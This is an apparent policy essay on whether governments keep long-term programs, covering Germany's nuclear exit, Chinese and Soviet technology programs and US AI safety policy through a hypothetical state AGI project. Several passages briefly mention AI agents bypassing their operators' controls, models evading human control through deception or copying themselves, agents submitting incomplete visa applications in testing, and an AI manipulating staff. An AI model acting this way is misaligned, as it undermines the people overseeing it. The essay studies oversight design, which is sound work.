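A government-appointed ethics commission concluded that Germany could give up nuclear power within ten years. On June 30 more than 80 percent of the members of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, voted to do so. The Left Party voted against the bill only because it wanted a faster exit. The law closed the eight idle reactors for good and restored the 2002 limits.

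The same coalition under Merkel held a majority when both laws passed, which helps explain how she could reverse the policy in days. A law that protected the 2010 extension from a future government of Social Democrats and Greens would have guarded against the wrong government, because the coalition that passed the extension also reversed it. An accident at an AI project abroad could change a government's safety strategy just as suddenly, making it either stricter or looser.

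### The last reactors

The 2011 law survived the next two changes in the governing coalition, probably because so many parties had voted for it. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 cut Germany's gas supply. Only three reactors were still running by then, and the law required them to close at the end of that year.

The governing coalition of the SPD, the Greens and the FDP was divided. Robert Habeck, the Green economy minister, reluctantly agreed to keep two of the reactors on standby until mid-April 2023. Christian Lindner, the FDP finance minister, wanted to run all three well into 2024. Chancellor Olaf Scholz, a Social Democrat, used his formal power to set policy and ordered all three to run until April 15, 2023, according to DW, Germany's international broadcaster. His order included the third reactor, as Lindner wanted, but kept Habeck's end date. In November the Bundestag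 amended the law to allow this and banned new fuel. The reactors closed on April 15, 105 days later than first planned.

Chancellor Friedrich Merz, who leads the CDU, governs with the SPD. He has long criticized the exit, and his party proposed checking whether the most recently closed reactors could restart, according to NEI Magazine's *Germany rethinks nuclear phaseout*. But in March 2026 he said the decision could not be undone, adding, "I regret this." In the German Environment Ministry's *Statement by Federal Environment Minister Carsten Schneider on nuclear power* (2026), Schneider, who belongs to the SPD, objected to spending more public money on what he called a high-risk technology. Without the SPD, Merz would need votes from the far-right Alternative for Germany, with which he refuses to work.

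Some people inside and outside the government still want to reconsider the exit. The energy minister has called it a "huge mistake" (World Nuclear News, *German energy minister calls nuclear phase-out 'huge mistake'*). In June 2026 former plant managers wrote to the government that a restart was technically feasible (World Nuclear News, *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants*, 2026). Euronews' *Kernenergie* (2026) reported another appeal by experts in November. But every closed reactor is now at some stage of dismantling, so a restart gets harder each year whatever the coalition decides. The chief executive of RWE, the country's largest electricity provider, has also said that private companies cannot currently afford to invest in small new reactors.

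### What the changes cost

The utilities sued over the 2011 law. Germany's Constitutional Court largely upheld the exit in 2016 but required compensation. Parliament passed a law in 2018 promising up to €1 billion, but the court found it inadequate in 2020, according to World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout*. In 2021 the government settled for about €2.43 billion. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million. The money was mainly for electricity that the companies had a right to produce under the old limits but could no longer generate in their own plants. In return they dropped their lawsuits, including an international arbitration case brought by Vattenfall, a Swedish company (NEI Magazine).

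Three German ministries said in a joint statement that the settlement had "no consequences for the nuclear phase-out", according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany agrees to pay energy companies over 2 billion euros*. The right to compensation made the reversal more expensive but did not prevent it, as with the termination costs of American contracts.

The exit may have cost the public far more than the settlement. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) estimated that the ten reactor closures between 2011 and 2017 cost $12 billion a year. It used a machine-learning model, trained on hourly data including demand, weather, fuel prices and the output of individual power plants, to predict how much electricity each plant would have produced each hour with and without the closures. Coal-fired plants and imported electricity were the largest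 replacements for the lost nuclear power. More than 70 percent of the cost came from an estimated 1,100 deaths a year caused by air pollution, according to Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power*.

Those figures imply that the researchers valued each death at roughly $7.6 million or more ($8.4 billion ÷ 1,100). If they had used half that value, the total would have fallen from $12 billion to less than $8 billion. The published version, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2022), gave estimates of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. It still concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the exit worthwhile. It used data up to 2019, according to *Out of phase*, an article by emLab, the research group of one of the paper's authors.

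Agora Energiewende (2021), an energy-transition think tank, objects that Germany more than replaced its nuclear power with renewables. Between 2010 and 2020, yearly nuclear generation fell by 76 TWh while renewable generation rose by 150 TWh, and coal generation also fell. Jarvis and his colleagues agree that renewables more than filled the gap. But they argue that if the reactors had kept running, the same wind and solar power would have replaced coal instead, and Germany would have burned about a third less coal for electricity.

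This reply assumes that Germany would have built as many wind turbines and solar panels if it had kept its reactors. It might have built fewer, because some of the political support for renewables came from people who wanted to replace nuclear power. But the 2010 government planned to expand renewables while keeping the reactors, which suggests that the assumption is roughly right.

Mark Delucchi, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Grist that the study answered too narrow a question. He said everyone already knew that coal was probably more harmful than nuclear power, and the more important question was how much nuclear power the world should have once it stops using fossil fuels. This is a fair criticism of applying the study to new reactors, but it does not weaken the estimate for reactors that Germany had already built and paid for.

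A newer preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, estimates that Germany could have avoided 5,800 deaths and 230 million tons of greenhouse gas emissions without the exit. Averaged over the twelve years from 2011 to 2023, that is about 480 deaths a year, less than half the earlier figure.

These estimates compare the exit with a Germany that kept its reactors open, so they don't measure the cost of changing course in 2011. The 2002 law, which Merkel had inherited, would have closed the reactors too. Seven of the eight reactors closed in 2011 had started by 1980 and would have reached 32 years by 2012, so the 2011 decision closed most of them only a little earlier than the 2002 law would have. Giving up the extension, which had been in force for about three months, had a larger effect.

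### China's crewed space program

Chinese officials often present long planning as a strength of one-party government, and the country's crewed space program is a good example. In September 1992, under Jiang Zemin, the party's top leaders approved a three-step plan to put people in orbit, then learn to dock spacecraft and run a small laboratory, and finally build a permanent space station.

The program followed that order. Yang Liwei became the first person to reach orbit on a Chinese spacecraft in October 2003, after Hu Jintao had become party leader. China launched its first small laboratory in 2011 and docked an uncrewed spacecraft with it that year. Under Xi Jinping, it launched the core of the permanent station in April 2021 and added two laboratory modules in 2022. The plan took thirty years and lasted through two changes of party leader. In the same period, NASA's goals for sending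 astronauts beyond Earth orbit changed several times.

One-party rule probably helped. Hu and Xi both rose through the party that had approved the plan, and neither had campaigned against his predecessor's space policy. The armed forces ran much of the program, and no opposition party could try to cut its funding in a yearly vote. The plan was also fairly modest. Each step depended on the one before, and China was building things that the Soviet Union and the United States had already shown to be possible.

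But a space station is weak evidence of a difference between political systems, because the United States has kept one too. Ronald Reagan proposed the American station in 1984. It survived the House by a single vote in 1993, and crews have lived on the International Space Station since 2000.

China had also abandoned an earlier attempt, which accounts that begin in 1992 leave out. It started planning a crewed spacecraft around 1970 and selected pilots, but dropped the project in 1972. Money was short, and the armed forces were in turmoil after the death of the defense minister, Lin Biao, whom the party accused of plotting a coup. Mao Zedong led China throughout the project.

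### The Y-10 airliner and the chip funds

China started work on the Y-10, a four-engine jet airliner, in 1970. It first flew in Shanghai in September 1980 and later reached Lhasa, but China stopped funding it in the mid-1980s, before it had carried paying passengers.

Mao had died in 1976, and Deng Xiaoping's government cared more about cost and was willing to buy foreign technology. In 1985 a Shanghai factory agreed to assemble airliners designed by McDonnell Douglas, an American company. The change of leaders probably contributed to the end of the Y-10, but the aircraft was also a poor product. It resembled the Boeing 707, a 1950s design, and China's airline had little interest in buying it. Cancelling the Y-10 may have been sensible, but it also broke up a team that had learned to design a large aircraft. China's next large airliner, the C919, did not enter service until 2023.

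China's government kept its goal of reducing dependence on foreign semiconductors but wasted money pursuing it. In 2014 it set up a national chip investment fund of about 139 billion yuan, more than $20 billion. In 2022 the party's anti-corruption investigators opened cases against several people who had managed the fund. Local governments also backed chip companies. One of these, Hongxin in Wuhan, planned a project worth about 128 billion yuan but ran out of money in 2020 and closed without selling any chips.

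The government responded with more investigations and more money, including a third round of the national fund in 2024 that was larger than the first two. Some Chinese manufacturers learned to make more advanced chips, so the money was not all wasted. But the steady goal seems to have made it easier for weak companies to attract funding, because local officials wanted to be seen supporting a national priority.

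### The Soviet Moon rocket

A change of leader redirected the Soviet Moon program without an election. In August 1964, under Nikita Khrushchev, the government approved a plan to land a cosmonaut on the Moon using a giant rocket, the N1, from Sergei Korolev's design bureau. A rival designer, Vladimir Chelomei, was to send cosmonauts around the Moon without landing. Chelomei was one of Khrushchev's favorites and employed Khrushchev's son. Other party leaders removed Khrushchev that October, and within about a year Korolev had taken over part of Chelomei's project.

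Korolev died in January 1966, and his deputy Vasily Mishin took over. The N1's first stage had 30 engines, and to save time and money, its builders did not fire the complete stage on the ground before launch. The N1 was launched four times between February 1969 and November 1972, and every launch failed. On the second launch, the rocket fell back and destroyed its launch pad, less than three weeks before Apollo 11 reached the Moon.

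In May 1974 the Soviet leadership replaced Mishin with Valentin Glushko, an engine designer who had quarreled with Korolev for years over fuels. Glushko stopped work on the N1 almost at once and began planning different rockets. Leonid Brezhnev led the party from 1964 to 1982, so replacing one technical manager was enough to end the program without a change of national leader.

As with Constellation, the new management cancelled a program that was already in trouble, and the Americans had won the race to the Moon five years earlier. But two more N1 rockets with improved engines were close to ready, and engineers hoped to launch one that summer. The program ended before they could find out whether it would work. Some of the engines survived in storage, and two modified ones powered an American rocket in 2013.

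### Failures that stay secret

The Soviet government did not announce the N1's failures, and for about twenty years it denied that it had tried to land anyone on the Moon. American spy satellites had photographed the rocket, but most of the public learned the story only around 1989, after censorship loosened. In 1980, a researcher counting cancelled programs from published sources would have missed one of the largest.

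This bias can make a closed system look much steadier than it is. Suppose an open country and a closed one each start 20 large programs, and half of each country's programs fail. Outsiders can find all 20 programs in the open country. The closed country announces its ten successes, but outsiders learn of only three of its failures, so its failure rate appears to be 23 percent (3 out of 13) instead of 50 percent.

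China is less secretive about space than the Soviet Union was, and it has publicized some corruption in the chip industry. But the party decides which investigations to announce, and it has little reason to publicize a project that a leader favored and then dropped. The number of long-running Chinese programs that outsiders can name is therefore poor evidence of how many survive.

### When a leader dies in office

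Governments can hide failed projects more easily than the death of a head of state. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) uses such deaths to test how much national leaders affect economic growth. An ordinary change of leader is a poor test because a weak economy may have caused it. A leader's death from a heart attack or plane crash comes at a more or less random time, so a lasting change in growth afterwards is better evidence that the leader mattered.

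Jones and Olken's data covered 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, 105 of whom died in office. They left out the 28 who were assassinated, because an assassination may itself be a response to conditions in the country. They had enough data to study 57 of the rest. For each one, they compared average growth in the five years before the year of death with that in the five years after it.

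Growth varies from year to year anyway, so they had to allow for chance. Their statistic, J, averages the squared changes in growth after scaling each one by the size that chance alone would produce in that country:

J = (1/Z) × Σ (growth after − growth before)² ÷ (2σ²/T)

Here Z is the number of deaths, σ² is the normal variance of yearly growth in the country, and T is the number of years on each side of a death, which is five. If leaders make no difference, J should be close to 1. Because the changes are squared, a death that helped growth counts as much as one that hurt it.

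Across all 57 deaths, J was 1.31. Chance alone would produce a value that high about 6 percent of the time, and a second test with fewer assumptions gave a probability of about 2 percent. Jones and Olken calculated that a leader one standard deviation better than average raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. Over ten years, that would leave the economy about 16 percent larger than under an average leader.

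The effect came from autocracies. For 29 autocrats, J was 1.62, a result that would occur by chance about 2 percent of the time. For 22 democratic leaders, it was 1.00, the value expected by chance. The comparison leaves out the other six leaders. After an autocrat died, growth changed more than usual, but it could either rise or fall.

Jones and Olken checked that growth did not predict when leaders would die. They also repeated the test with the dates moved back five or six years, when no death had occurred, and found no effect. The main weakness is that the groups are small. With only 22 deaths, the test could easily miss a modest effect of democratic leaders, so it cannot show that they have none.

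Political parties also seemed to matter. Jones and Olken found strong effects among nine autocrats who ruled without parties, and none among 15 whose countries had parties. This somewhat supports the claim that one-party states are steadier than personal dictatorships, because a party can outlive its leader and limit what the next leader changes.

China under Mao does not fit that claim well. It had a powerful ruling party, yet Jones and Olken chose it as one of their most dramatic examples of a leader's effect on growth. Growth averaged 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent after his death in 1976. Jones and Olken suggest that the forced collectivization of farming and the Cultural Revolution were among the policies that held growth back. The party did not stop those policies while Mao was alive, but after he died it stayed in power and changed its economic policy completely.

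Later studies have used other sources of chance. In 2009 Jones and Olken compared assassinations that killed a leader with attempts that failed, since luck often decides whether an attempt succeeds. A country was 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after a failed attempt. They found no comparable effect for democratic leaders.

Sebastian Ottinger and Nico Voigtländer studied European monarchs from the tenth to the eighteenth century, who inherited power regardless of ability. Royal families often married relatives, and inbreeding made some rulers less capable for reasons unrelated to the condition of the country. In a 2025 article, they found that states did better under more capable rulers, but not where a parliament limited the monarch's power. Their data don't include modern autocracies, which makes the similar result more convincing.

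These studies measured growth, political change and the fortunes of states, but did not follow technology programs. Jones and Olken found no persuasive evidence that a leader's death changed fiscal policy, which would be closer to rocket funding than those outcomes are, and their list of deaths includes no Soviet leader. The results are still relevant to a program that one leader personally protects, because if little else constrains that leader's successor, the program's future depends heavily on who the successor is.

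### Keeping a goal and correcting an error

China's space program shows that a government can correct a mistake without giving up its goal. In July 2017 a Long March 5 rocket failed because of a fault in one of its engines. China needed a version of that rocket to launch the heavy parts of its space station, so it redesigned the engine and did not fly the rocket again until December 2019. This delayed the station but did not change its purpose.

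Engineers in the Soviet Moon program kept launching a first stage that they had never tested as a whole, and the program was cancelled just as they had an improved version to try. Secrecy made the testing problem worse, because no outside auditor or journalist could publicly question the lack of a ground test. American missile defense officials made a similar mistake with their interceptors, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported it.

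Germany can correct its policies easily but has trouble sustaining them. Whether the 2011 decision to leave nuclear power was a correction or a mistake is still in dispute, and Germans can argue about it in public. Researchers have published estimates of the deaths attributed to it, a court made the government pay for breaking its promises, and a serving minister can condemn the result, but no reactor has returned to service. A government can dismiss engineers and dismantle equipment much faster than its successor can replace them, and the same would be true of an AGI project's testing staff and laboratories.

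A one-party state could probably keep a written safety strategy for AGI longer than a government that may lose the next election. But if the strategy were wrong, the people most likely to notice would work for the officials who had approved it. If the top leader decided to abandon the strategy, little would stop him, and other countries might not find out.

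## Federal AI safety policy from Biden to Trump

The United States has changed presidents once since it began making safety rules for advanced AI. Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it on the day he returned to office. This single case involved rules for private companies rather than a government-run project, but it is the most direct evidence available of how a change of administration could affect a state AGI project, because it involved the same technology and some of the same kinds of testing.

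### What Executive Order 14110 required

Biden's AI executive order was 110 pages long, the longest in history, according to Brookings' *One year later, how has the White House AI Executive Order delivered* (2024). It mostly assigned work to federal agencies, but one section used the Defense Production Act, a law on industry and national defense, to demand information from companies.

That section covered "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable AI models that could seriously threaten security. The order (Federal Register, 2023) gives three examples: a model that makes it much easier for non-experts to produce biological or nuclear weapons, one that automates powerful cyberattacks, and one that evades human control through deception. Companies had to report their training plans and how they protected a model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) from theft. They also had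 to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behavior. These included tests of whether a model could copy itself.

Until the Commerce Department set its own thresholds, the reporting rule applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them. Running at its theoretical maximum, a cluster of that size would reach the main threshold in 1 million seconds, or about 11.6 days.

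If a model failed a test, Biden's order required the company to disclose the result and describe its safety measures. The order did not let the government block a release or stop a training run.

The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write guidelines for developing and testing AI safely. The Energy Department had to build tools to check whether AI could help people create nuclear, biological or chemical threats. After a year, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) said that agencies had finished every action due, more than 100 of them. The actions varied widely in importance. Axios' *AI executive order hits 1 year mark* (2024) mentions a report on AI in criminal justice and guidance for contractors that use technology in hiring.

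### What the revocation ended

The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's AI executive order, saying it stifled innovation, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Ends Biden-Era AI Executive Order*. Trump repealed it on January 20, 2025, which ended the instruction to make companies report. In a fact sheet quoted by the law firm Davis Polk, the White House said the order had imposed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies. That complaint was more reasonable about the order as a whole than about the reporting rule, which covered only very large models and computing clusters and a smaller class of biological models.

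The work agencies had already finished under Biden's order remained after Trump revoked it. Later that week, Trump signed a second order, making it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). It required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, then suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. They also had 60 days to revise two budget office memos on how agencies use and buy AI. Trump left in place Biden's separate order on power and federal land for AI data centers, at least on the day of the revocation (Shepardson, 2025, *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks*).

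At the time, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) thought the new administration might repeal everything and start again, or might keep the measures that supported American leadership and remove the burdens on companies, which is closer to what happened.

| Under Biden | What happened to it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reports from AI developers | Ended when Trump revoked the order | Dropped |
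| Work agencies had completed under the order | Officials reviewed it for conflicts with the new policy | Varied |
| Budget office memos on agencies' own AI | Trump ordered a revision | Kept in revised form |
| Order supporting AI data centers | Trump did not repeal it on his first day | Kept at first |
| Voluntary government testing of new models | Continued under the second Trump administration | Kept |
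| AI Safety Institute | Received a new mission and two new names | Renamed and redirected |

Trump could end the companies' reporting requirement by signing an order. The testing organization survived, but it has since had trouble keeping leaders and publishing its findings.

### An institute with three names

NIST set up the AI Safety Institute in the year after Biden's order, according to MeriTalk (2024). In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test major new models before release. These agreements were voluntary, so Trump's revocation of the order did not end them. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after Trump took office. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new mission emphasized national security risks and the competitiveness of American companies.

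The US center for AI safety is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The center lost two directors in 2026 without a change of president. The first, hired in April, was out within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has also run the center since then.

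The center also stopped publishing reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It continued other work, and in October it joined the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency in issuing ten voluntary practices for responding when AI agents bypass their operators' controls. These include shutting down the unwanted behavior, confirming that it is contained before the agents resume work, and notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

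That month Scale AI, an AI data and testing company, published a 600-question test, developed with the center, on chemistry that could have both harmless and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that Scale tested about 30 models and found that they usually answered even when they identified a question as having a possible harmful use. The partnership dates from February 2025, so the center was still taking on technical work just after the change of president.

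Guidance and test questions help developers and evaluators do better work, but they cannot replace the missing reports because they do not show Congress or the public whether a particular model passed.

### Moving the center closer to the president

In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center. A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move.

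Supporters think the center could gain influence and perhaps money. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress the center's findings to please the technology industry. The center's arrangement has no basis in law, unlike the Naval Reactors director's access to top officials, and both of its new supervisors are political appointees. The move might make the center's work more influential now but easier for the next president to disrupt.

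Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has proposed giving the center a basis in law. The House science committee approved his bill in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Agencies created by statute faced about half the risk of closure in David Lewis's data, so the bill could help the center last. But it would only authorize funding, and a statute alone would not ensure that the center published its results. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

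### From no guardrails to a "cop on the beat"

Trump's AI policy has also changed during his second term. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept some safety work, including the recommendation on incident response that the center acted on in October 2026. But in September 2026, while some AI executives were calling for a slower pace, he rejected AI guardrails. According to Axios, he said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president.

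About two weeks later, on September 29, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House accord. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The commitments are voluntary, though MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Trump called them "morally binding". The administration has not said how it will monitor them.

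The administration argues that cooperating with AI companies will keep the United States ahead. Vice President JD Vance favored working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, argues that known and unknown risks grow when the United States is not leading in AI (InfoCom, *Ο Τραμπ ανακοίνωσε ομάδα για την AI μετά τη συμφωνία αυτορρύθμισης*, 2026). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said after the meeting that by working with Trump "we can win safely" (The Tribune, *Inaugurating the era of Super Intelligence*).

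The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by evaluators they choose. An outside auditor chosen by the company would not fully answer that objection. Government testing could help, but only if someone outside the company and the White House could see the results.

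On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The White House said in a fact sheet that the new name better conveys what the technology can do, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* described the change as an attempt to improve the technology's image, and cited a poll in which 71 percent of respondents wanted stricter guardrails.

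The name does not change which systems federal law covers, but Kratsios has until late November to propose a legal definition of super intelligence and related amendments. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026), these proposals will probably extend to the laws that authorize NIST's work on AI standards. If so, a change of terminology could lead Congress to reconsider the law behind the center's work.

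On October 4 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Clayton that reports to the president and his chief of staff. The other leaders are the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). At its first meeting, the group asked the president's science advisory council to study risks in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of AI models, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026).

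The Force is also considering whether to make AI companies report incidents. Clayton said on October 17 that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat". He cited a case in which Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the Force's charter proposes examining a legal duty to notify the government of security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards.

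Less than two years after Trump ended one reporting rule, his officials were considering another. The incidents of summer 2026 probably explain much of the shift, as the Fukushima accident did for the change in Angela Merkel's nuclear policy in Germany. The new rule would cover less than Biden's. If a company's private tests showed that a model above the threshold could help someone make a biological weapon, Biden's order would have required the company to report the result. A rule limited to incidents might not require a report until something went wrong.

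### The midterms and the next Congress

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, said that the Force lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress, and Josh Gottheimer, another House Democrat, asked whether it would produce real protections or only publicity. Trahan is right about its legal position, because the next president could disband the Force and ignore the accord without asking Congress.

Early counts from the November 2026 elections gave her party, the Democrats, majorities in both chambers of Congress, according to Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*. They had won at least 54 seats in the Senate and 252 in the House, with 2 Senate and 25 House races undecided. Novak expects the new majorities to start investigations, which could include asking the center for its unpublished reports.

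Passing an AI safety law would be harder. Even if Democrats won every undecided race, their 56 senators and 277 representatives would still need Republican votes to end debate in the Senate and to override a veto in either chamber. A mandatory reporting law would therefore probably need Trump's support, and the Force may give him a proposal he can accept. Its report is due within 120 days, by about February 1, 2027, a month after the new Congress convenes.

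## Whether a state AGI project could keep its safety strategy

Biden's AI order and Trump's accord both dealt with private companies. If the government built AGI itself, a new president would take over the developer as well as the rules. No such project exists yet, but people with very different politics have called for one.

### Proposals for a state project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Three months later Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", according to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* in War on the Rocks.

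Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 in "The Project", chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*. He thought the leading companies might merge more or less voluntarily and work for the government much as Boeing does, with a few hundred core researchers at a secure site. He argued that no private company could protect a superintelligent system from Chinese spies, so the country would need a government project "regardless of the Administration". Even if he is right, each administration could run the project under different rules.

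In January 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, proposed several AGI programs at once. Its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump’s Transition Team* recommends putting one on a military base, with a general leading it and the president's AI czar overseeing it. The czar would probably leave with the president, and the next president could reassign the general.

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) prefer the Apollo program to the Manhattan Project as a model because Apollo was public and civilian-led. They estimate that each program cost about 0.4 percent of GDP a year, or $100 billion a year today. They argue that secret, militarized development would make the public more suspicious of AI and could start an arms race with China.

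Others disagree about whether the government should run AGI development at all. The Washington Examiner opinion article *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025) favors a government partnership with companies, like the partnership that sped up Covid-19 vaccines. It cites a workshop where forecasters and AI policy experts doubted that the government could manage the work directly, because most of the talent is in private companies. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and says oligarchs should not control it.

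The closest existing program to a state AGI project is the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which began with an executive order in November 2025. Its goal is to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026), so it is not an AGI project. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 projects in the first year. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and that companies have pledged another $2.5 billion, partly in computing and access to AI models.

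Both chambers of Congress rejected a $1.2 billion request for the department's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027, and a Senate draft would limit Genesis work to about $468 million. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, told FedScoop that this "decade-long endeavor" needs Congress to adopt it as its own. He has also denied reports that his office is diverting money from other research to Genesis. The mission would run until about 2035, and the presidents who take office in 2029 and 2033 could each revoke the order that established it.

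### Rules for a centralized project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes the rules a state project might follow. Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts in AI safety and governance, and she takes no position on whether the government should start such a project.

Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, perhaps quarterly. They would also report whenever a system showed a dangerous capability from a set list, and each time effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a set multiple. Hastings-Woodhouse cites as precedents company policies that required new tests at every twofold, fourfold or sixfold increase.

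If a project had to report each time its effective compute doubled, 64-fold growth would require six reports. A new project head could cut that to two by changing one number, so that reports were due only after each sixfold increase.

For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that has carried urgent intelligence warnings to the president since 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests a panel where project staff could dispute safety decisions, anonymously if they wished.

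Any member of the technical staff could also stop a training run. A designated colleague, kept away from the AI system so that it could not manipulate them, would carry out the order. Within about an hour, the person who stopped the run would have to justify the decision to the project's compliance and risk teams. More senior people would have to approve longer pauses, and the safety board would make the final decision on whether to resume.

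The board would also vote at fixed checkpoints, such as before a training run or before the project's own researchers used a new system. The technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the next step was safe enough. Approval would require a supermajority. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that researchers may not be able to make such a case for very advanced systems, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary.

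Two other groups would check the project from inside. An audit team, possibly under a special inspector general, would look for weaknesses in its safety methods. At each checkpoint, a separate risk team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but it would have no say in whether to proceed.

Hastings-Woodhouse wants an act of Congress to give the board its powers and wants the law changed to protect whistleblowers. She doesn't specify the legal form of most other features, but the likely forms are fairly clear.

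| Feature | Likely legal form | Who could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting triggers | Board rule or internal order | A majority of the board, or the project's head |
| Protection for staff who dissent | Statute | Congress, or managers who ignore it |
| Staff power to stop a run | Internal order, and a contract clause if a company runs the training | The project's head |
| Checkpoints and supermajority votes | Statute | Congress and the president |
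| Board with binding authority | Statute | The president, by dismissing members; the Senate, by not confirming new ones |
| Special inspector general | Statute | The president, by dismissal; Congress, by cutting the office's money |
| Risk team | Internal office with yearly funding | The project's head |

Reporting may be the easiest of these to weaken. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the board could change the reporting requirements by a simple majority, because these changes are reversible. But if looser requirements let a dangerous capability go unreported, the board might approve a training run that it could not undo.

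### Whether the board could keep its members

Congress probably could not protect this board's members from removal today. One of Hastings-Woodhouse's models for the board is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose five members make binding safety rules. *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (National Law Review, 2026) notes that those members' protection from removal is in doubt after *Trump v. Slaughter*.

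Her other model, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, has weaker powers. The Energy Department must answer its recommendations but can reject them. Members of an advisory board like that would probably be easier to protect from dismissal, so a project may have to choose between giving its board binding authority and keeping its members safe from dismissal.

Congress could instead divide the work between two boards. Each large training run would need the first board's approval, and the president could dismiss that board's members. The second board would only test systems and report to Congress, and its members would be protected from dismissal. If a president filled the first board with allies, the second could still report its test results to Congress.

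Voting rules would make the approving board a little more independent of the president. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has five seats, and one party can hold no more than three. If an AGI board copied that limit and required four votes, a president would need at least one vote from outside the president's party. But the president would nominate that member too, and might find an independent who agreed with the administration.

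### A hypothetical transition in January 2029

Suppose Trump creates an AGI project by executive order in March 2027 and places it in the Energy Department. The order copies Hastings-Woodhouse's thresholds and sets up a five-member safety board, but Congress passes no law to support either. The project has $3 billion for fiscal 2029 and plans to spend $150 million of it on safety testing. Of its 100 testers, 30 are federal employees and 70 work for a contractor. Trump cannot be elected again, so someone else will probably inherit the project on January 20, 2029.

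That afternoon, the new president could revoke the order that set the thresholds, as Trump did with Executive Order 14110, or keep the order and raise the thresholds. They could also abolish the board or replace its members the same day. A training run that had been waiting for the board's approval could then start at once.

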